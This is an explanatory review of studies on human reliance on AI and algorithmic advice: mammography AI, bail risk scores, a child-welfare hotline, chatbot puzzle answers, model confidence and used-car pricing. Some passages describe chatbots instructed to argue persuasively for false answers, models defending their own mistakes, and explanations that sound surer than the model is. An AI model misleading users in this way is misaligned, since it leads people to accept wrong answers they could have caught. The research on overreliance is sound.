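An experiment with planted errors shows how people respond to wrong advice, but the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. With 30% of the advice wrong, as in Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 5% were wrong, they would rate about 77% correctly, assuming they responded to right and wrong advice as before.

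Radiologists might respond differently to wrong recommendations in a clinic than in a study. People who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one and might catch a smaller share. On the other hand, radiologists in a clinic usually have earlier images to compare and a real patient to answer for. Researchers also fill their test sets with far more cancers than a screening programme would see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that this may make readers more vigilant, and treats its results as comparisons between ways of working, not estimates of error rates in practice.

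Planted errors also differ from an AI's real mistakes, which tend to fall on difficult cases that people often get wrong too. In Taib's experiment, for example, readers working alone correctly cleared only 21% of the women whose mammograms set off false alarms. Researchers can plant an error on an easy case that the doctor would have judged correctly alone, so the wrong recommendation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Planted errors may therefore exaggerate the harm that a typical mistake does.

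*Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

The overall effect of AI in breast screening looks good. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 without, with the same rate of false alarms. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, and slightly fewer women were called back with AI. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI also found fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, in the AI group. If radiologists had missed many cancers they would otherwise have caught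 because the AI didn't flag them, interval cancers should have increased.

In the MASAI trial, the AI advised radiologists and also sorted the mammograms, about 90% of which went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. The trial's results therefore don't show that radiologists judged the AI's advice well.

Radiologists in routine screening can also be too reluctant to follow AI. DOTmed reports that ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, used an AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Radiologists then discussed the flagged mammograms and decided whom to call back. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists called back 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women called back on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4%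 of those called back on one radiologist's flag alone.

That works out at about ten cancers found per 1,000 AI-only flags and five per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, although the radiologists followed up a third as many of the AI's flags. They may have dismissed too many of the AI's warnings, or they may have been good at picking out the few that mattered. Which is true depends on how many of the women they did not call back had cancer, and those cancers could take years to appear.

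## Judges and child-protection staff who override risk scores

Many American judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant won't return to court if released before trial, often with a recommendation to release or detain, and they frequently override it. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody ever finds out whether that person would have returned, whereas a cancer usually comes to light eventually if a radiologist wrongly dismisses an AI's warning. Child-protection staff use similar scores to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Both groups have more experience than most people in experiments and know things about each case that the algorithm doesn't, so they should have a better chance of knowing when to override.

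### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge orders detention instead. The override was worthwhile only if the defendant would have missed court or committed a crime after release, which researchers can't observe because the defendant is in jail. If the judge instead releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, researchers can see what the defendant does. A count of the overrides that went wrong would therefore include only the lenient ones. Researchers can't infer what detained defendants would have done from released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had good reasons for detaining some and releasing others.

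Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a way around this. In the invented example below, three judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random, so the groups should be about equally risky. Misconduct means missing court or being rearrested before trial.

| | Strict judge | Middling judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Misconduct among those released | 84 (12%) | 104 (13%) | 126 (14%) |
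| Misconduct if the judge had released the rest | 66 of 300 (22%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Researchers can observe only the first two rows. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 extra defendants released, so if a judge released all 1,000, the rate would presumably be 15%, or 150 people. Because the groups are alike, the 150 applies to all three judges, and subtracting each judge's observed misconduct from it gives the last row.

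The same method shows how the algorithm would have done by itself. Researchers take the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores and estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if a judge had released them all. If that rate is 11%, the algorithm would have beaten the middling judge, who released the same number of people and had a rate of 13%. Matching the release rates matters because a judge who prefers to release more people would otherwise seem bad at assessing risk.

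### Bail judges and their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm calculated risk scores from facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and detaining the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

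About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and 10% did better. The 2025 journal version gives the same 90% figure. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Overrides help only when people reject wrong advice sufficiently more often than right advice, which few of these judges seem to have done.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The averages are consistent with this estimate. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct.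 However, the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if it is too low by that much, the figure for detained defendants rises to nearly 15%.

Monetary bail may explain part of this poor performance. Judges often set a bail amount instead of ordering detention outright, and the study counts anyone who didn't pay as detained, so detention depended partly on whether defendants could raise the money. The weaker judges set monetary bail more often than the stronger ones and did particularly badly when they used it. They may have misjudged what defendants could afford as well as the risk those defendants posed.

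The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so their success didn't come from deferring to it more. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges.

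The stronger judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that included the defendant's address, phone number and any warnings from court staff. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. They paid less attention to the staff's warnings, which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

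The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

These contrasts are rough because the data on each judge are noisy. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as strong unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so some "strong" judges probably also did worse. But judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, which suggests that the differences between judges were not just luck.

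### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All the judges in that city saw the algorithm's advice, so the study can't show whether the advice helped them. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges at bail hearings saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely studied risk score, in a randomly chosen half of cases. The recommendation was either cash bail, which defendants must deposit to leave jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

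*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. The percentages below come from counts in the 2024 preprint.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended: judge agreed | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond recommended: judge agreed | 85.1% | 88.6% |
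| All cases: judge agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| All cases: judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who couldn't see the recommendation still agreed with it 70% of the time, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, researchers might have mistaken all of that agreement for reliance. The recommendation also barely changed the overall use of cash bail, so it mainly affected which defendants had to pay.

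Ben-Michael and colleagues again faced unseen outcomes when they tested whether the judges' decisions improved. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. But the recommendations appeared at random, so both halves of the trial should contain the same share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges in one half give signature bonds to more of these defendants, they must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on fewer. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

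*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the completed trial, showing judges the recommendations made no significant difference to new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new crime when the judge had seen the recommendation and 27% when the judge had not.

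The judges didn't necessarily handle the advice badly, because it may have been of little use. Griffin and colleagues point out that defendants with high risk scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. They also estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect advice about bail could not have prevented much misconduct.

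Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the Wisconsin assessment would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. The assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by holding the algorithm to each judge's release rate, whereas the Wisconsin analysis compared the assessment as it stood. In Wisconsin, the judges' unaided decisions were clearly better than the assessment's recommendations only if imposing unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again.

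In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on algorithms in criminal courts and concluded that the algorithms have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Most of the bail judges made poor use of their extra information, but staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used theirs well. Call workers there decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them an algorithm that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

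The county later discovered that some of the program's searches of county records had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated some scores from false information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score that workers saw. Most scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

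Call workers approved investigations in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They did even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they approved almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Some outcomes are missing here too, because nobody visited the families whose reports the call workers had turned down.

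The call workers knew what the caller had said, and they could open the same county records that the program had misread. A parent's history might count as zero in the score but appear correctly on the worker's screen. The workers had learned to screen calls before the program was introduced, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. The program didn't explain its scores or list the facts behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault from such a list, or might have decided that they no longer needed to look at the records.

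These errors were easier to catch than an ordinary wrong prediction, because the program had used incorrect data and the hotline workers had the correct information. A bail judge usually has to decide whether a prediction based on correct data is wrong, which is much harder to check. The hotline study is good evidence that people can correct an algorithm when they have better information, but it doesn't show that they could improve on its scores when it worked properly.

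Workers who read the records and ignored the score would also have appeared to catch its errors. The workers don't seem to have ignored it completely, since they sent 58% of the highest-risk cases for investigation before they had the algorithm and 71% afterwards. But once they had it, they sent these cases for investigation about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct. If the displayed score had caused the increase, they would probably have sent the cases with low scores less often. Having the algorithm may have led workers to read the records more carefully.

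### Knowing when to trust oneself

People need some idea of how likely they and the algorithm are to be right to decide when to override it. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants made predictions about loan applicants or defendants awaiting trial, with help from an algorithm whose advice the researchers presented in several ways. The algorithm for defendants used five facts, including age, type of offence and number of prior arrests.

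Almost every way of presenting the advice made people's predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't effectively judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's in any condition, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. They also showed racial bias in how they used its advice. They could therefore have become more accurate by following generally good advice more often, without being able to spot the bad advice.

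The participants had no legal training, so the results don't show that judges have the same weaknesses. Green and Chen also needed to know the outcome of each case, so they used only defendants whom courts had released. This left out the people whom judges had found too risky to release. Participants might have judged their own accuracy better if the cases had included more defendants with obvious warning signs.

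### Blame for a bad override

At one hearing in Dane County, a prosecutor asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. PBS Wisconsin reports that the court official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the Public Safety Assessment. The official may have taken the assessment as evidence that the defendant was low-risk. Following it also offered some protection, since an official can cite the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime.

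McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how a recommendation can change the weight a decision-maker gives to a mistake. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a judge considers wrongly releasing someone three times as bad as wrongly detaining someone. The judge should then detain any defendant whose risk of misconduct is above 25%, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 3).

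If the algorithm recommends detention, a release that goes wrong will look reckless. Suppose the judge therefore treats it as five times as bad as a wrongful detention. The level of risk above which the judge detains then falls to 17%. If the algorithm recommends release, the judge can share the blame, and a release that goes wrong may feel only 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention, which raises the threshold to 40%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk between 17% and 40% will therefore follow either recommendation, even if it doesn't change the judge's estimate of the risk.

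In signal detection terms, blame changes judges' criterion but not their sensitivity. Judges are responding to what will happen to them if they depart from the algorithm and turn out to be wrong. They are not overestimating the algorithm, so warning them about automation bias might not help.

Most algorithms give judges new information and a recommendation at the same time, so the effect of the recommendation alone is hard to test. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a case where only the recommendation was new. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a short summary of the study, bail judges in Kentucky already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a cut-off. Recommending leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline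 cases, although the algorithm's predictions had not changed.

Albright interprets this as a sign that judges face less blame for mistakes when they follow a recommendation. Another possibility is that judges could infer from the recommendations, but not from the scores, how much risk the state considered acceptable. A judge who was unsure whether a middling score justified release might follow the recommendation without thinking about blame. Both explanations imply that turning a score into a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds nothing to what the judge knows about the defendant.

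Elections provide another test, because judges have more to lose from being blamed just before a vote, while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could a wish to look tough on crime. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the judges also detained more of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

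## Chatbot answers to reasoning and knowledge questions

Most people can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, whereas a judge at a bail hearing can't check a prediction about what a defendant will do. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

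Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven such questions in three experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In total, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

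In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1, so they had a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and a very strong tendency to accept its answers.

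The table shows how often people answered correctly in the first and third experiments. The chatbot figures include questions where people chose not to consult it.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

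The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy less than the 79.8% suggests. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42% of the questions it got wrong, but their accuracy on those questions was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without it. They would probably have been wrong anyway in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, because the chatbot made the same mistakes people tend to make themselves. Some may have taken its answer as confirmation of their own first thought.

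### Not checking an answer that can be checked

A radiologist has to read the whole mammogram to check an AI's all-clear, but people could often check the chatbot's answers to these questions with a single sum. They therefore seem to have accepted wrong answers largely because they didn't check them. People without the chatbot also got more than half of the questions wrong, often presumably because they didn't check their own first answer, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

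Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. The 73.2% includes anyone who worked through the problem and made the same mistake as the chatbot, so it overstates how often people accepted an answer without thinking.

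In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the screen activity of 77 participants as they solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Those who accepted more errors tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Those who caught more read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Some participants hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check because it may defend its mistake.

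The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Their accuracy was only about five points higher, so they were more overconfident. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Some extra confidence was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the chatbot would be wrong half the time.

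### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Participants with the limit consulted the chatbot no more often than those without one. Among people who used it at least twice, those with the limit got 71% of questions right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without a limit. Good advice could therefore more than make up for the lack of time, though people who chose to use the chatbot may have differed from the rest in other ways.

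In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so greater suspicion alone does not explain the difference. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, while c differed much less (−0.8 against −1.0). Bonuses and feedback seem to have improved discernment, whereas customising Solomon's baseball simulator only made people more willing to accept its advice.

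Much of this improvement probably came from people solving the puzzles better. Bonuses and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can easily reject an answer of 10. But people who solve more puzzles alone have more right answers that a wrong chatbot can change. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points in the group with bonuses and feedback, and by 12 points in the other group. The first group did no better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone.

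Shaw and Nave tested bonuses and feedback only together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. People could learn from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, and the bonus gave them a reason to look for those mistakes. The feedback came after each answer, so it could help only with later questions. Because the chatbot's errors were random, people also couldn't learn from the feedback which kinds of answer to distrust.

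### When following the chatbot is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Working alone, their participants got fewer than half of the questions right, so anyone who expected the chatbot to do better had good reason to follow it. A person may also reasonably decide that an answer isn't worth checking. But the case for deferring is weaker here than it was for the students who watched drifting dots, because those students could learn little by looking longer, while a little arithmetic would have exposed many of the chatbot's mistakes.

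Half of the chatbot's answers were planted errors, far more than people would meet in ordinary use. If people responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the first experiment, a chatbot would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, compared with 46% alone. Anyone who copied its every answer would score 95%, so people would lose more by failing to consult it than by trusting it too much.

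As in the medical experiments, the planted errors could also be on easier questions than real errors would be. Current assistants would rarely get such puzzles wrong unless instructed to. The 79.8% figure is therefore evidence that people often skip easy checks, but it is a poor estimate of how often they accept an assistant's ordinary mistakes.

### What people learn from feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without bonuses. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

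In their third experiment, 420 students got advice from GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, GPT-4.5 always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average). About half of the students saw only a one-line recommendation, and the rest had a conversation with GPT-4.5. The table shows how many students in the conversation group gave up their correct answer.

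| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who received no feedback trusted a chatbot that had always been wrong at least as much as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). Students who received feedback learned whether their chatbot tended to be right or wrong, but those who had seen it get four questions right were the most likely to believe it when it was wrong. They could have caught the error only by examining the answer itself, which Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done more often when they had a bonus and feedback.

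The chatbot's arguments also made a difference. After a conversation with the chatbot, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% when students saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for advice from GPT-5 and 0.8 for advice from people, but being right did not help human advisers by a statistically significantly larger amount than it helped GPT-5. One possible reason for the difference is that human advisers found false answers hard to defend, whereas GPT-5 could argue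 fluently for either side. Ordinary assistants are not instructed to argue for false answers, so these rates show how persuasive a chatbot can be rather than how often one misleads people.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in the answer it gives, but users usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' confidence with that of people who had read their answers and explanations. The 301 participants estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o were to be right.

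Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% are right, the calibration error for that group is 0.30. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

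| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people with usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people with usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

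With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the models. Under the signal detection model, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 0.3 for people and about 1 for the models.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, and participants could not have known that the selection was unusually hard. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because the models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than participants did on the same questions.

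Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were most confident after long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. People seem to have treated length itself as a sign of quality.

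Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". The researchers had varied this wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording fit the model's confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%. This "matched wording", as the table labels it, narrowed both gaps for all three models.

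They chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with the usual explanations.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. The warning would be more useful to a doctor who can order another test or a student who can open a textbook.

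### What the assistant can do

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that human experts hedge and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts others to question their advice, whereas AI "carries few markers of doubt". Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce whatever text best supports it.

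The simplest remedy is for an assistant's stated confidence to vary with the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It is right on 57 of the 60 answers it gives with high confidence and 23 of the 40 it gives with low confidence. A user has time to check 40 answers and finds every error in them. If all the answers sound equally sure, the user has to pick 40 at random and will find about eight of the 20 errors. If the assistant marks the 40 doubtful answers, the user will find 17. A warning under every answer helps no more than equal confidence in all of them, because it doesn't identify which answers to check.

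An assistant can also back down when it is wrong. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the language models were instructed to defend an assigned answer. They abandoned it in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 conversations when it was true. People who initially disagreed with the assigned answer were persuaded 71% of the time if the models kept defending it, but only 8% of the time if the models gave it up. Only GPT-4.5 backed down. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 did so most often, and perhaps because it followed the instructions more strictly.

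*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on an assistant's wrong answers more than an impersonal expression of doubt did. In the paper's experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions after seeing GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words with the highest uncertainty.

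None of these displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. People who saw a score for each step opened links on 32% of questions, versus 56% for people who saw none, and they also searched the web less. They may have felt that the scores were a substitute for checking. The scores may also have been too poor to help, since the researchers did not select them for quality and models are often overconfident when wrong.

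An assistant's stated doubt can be no more reliable than the confidence estimate behind it. With an AUC of 0.75, GPT-3.5 would assign higher confidence to the wrong answer in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Newer models may do better, but they will still give some wrong answers with high confidence. Users who learn to check only the answers marked as doubtful may miss these errors more often, much as radiologists missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

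## Used-car prices and the effect of showing the AI's reasoning

An AI system can show its reasoning as well as its confidence, which might help people spot its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed used cars before. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had worked out the right answers beforehand.

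Participants saw each car's photographs, its specifications (such as mileage and age) and a verdict from GPT-5.1. The researchers had asked the model about every car three times, once with only the photographs and price, once with only the specifications and price, and once with everything. They used the third answer as the advice, which was right for 75% of the cars. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else from the AI. The others also saw the photo-based and specification-based verdicts, or a short explanation of the advice, or all three verdicts with an explanation of each.

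The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. Participants could not discover that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because they never learned the right answers. They also had no financial reason to check the advice carefully, since everyone received the same payment.

Participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's recommendations. Out of every 100, they overrode 20.8 that were right and 9.7 that were wrong, so they lost more than two right answers for each one they gained. Overriding the same number at random would have included 7.6 wrong recommendations, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to override.

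### The same discernment with a lower threshold

The table shows how each display affected people's decisions.

| | Advice only | With separate verdicts | With an explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 67.8% | 72.1% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 56.2% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.56 |
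| Decisions right | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

These rates cover all the cars that each group judged, including those on which the separate verdicts conflicted. Each group of 60 people made 720 decisions about right advice and 240 about wrong advice. For the plainest display, the formulas from signal detection theory give

d′ = Z(0.678) − Z(0.562) = 0.462 − 0.156 ≈ 0.31

c = −0.5 × (0.462 + 0.156) ≈ −0.31

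and for the richest display they give

d′ = Z(0.774) − Z(0.646) = 0.752 − 0.375 ≈ 0.38

c = −0.5 × (0.752 + 0.375) ≈ −0.56

If we treat every decision as independent, the difference of 0.07 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance. The difference of 0.25 in c has a standard error of about 0.07, so the richest display clearly made people readier to accept advice. There is no good evidence that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong, but a modest improvement remains possible because the experiment included only 16 cars with wrong advice.

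Even the low d′ may overstate how well people judged the advice. Someone who ignored the AI and priced 56% of the cars correctly would agree with 56% of its right verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.30. The observed d′ therefore reflects both people's knowledge of cars and their handling of advice. It isn't comparable with the 0.43 from the ten datasets, which covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

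People made more correct decisions with the richest display because most of the advice was right. Per 100 cars, they accepted about 7.2 more right recommendations and 2.1 more wrong ones than people with the plainest display, a net gain of 5.1 correct decisions. The change in c alone would have produced about four of those five extra correct decisions. If the acceptance rates for right and for wrong advice stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the richest display would lower people's accuracy when the AI was right less than about 47% of the time.

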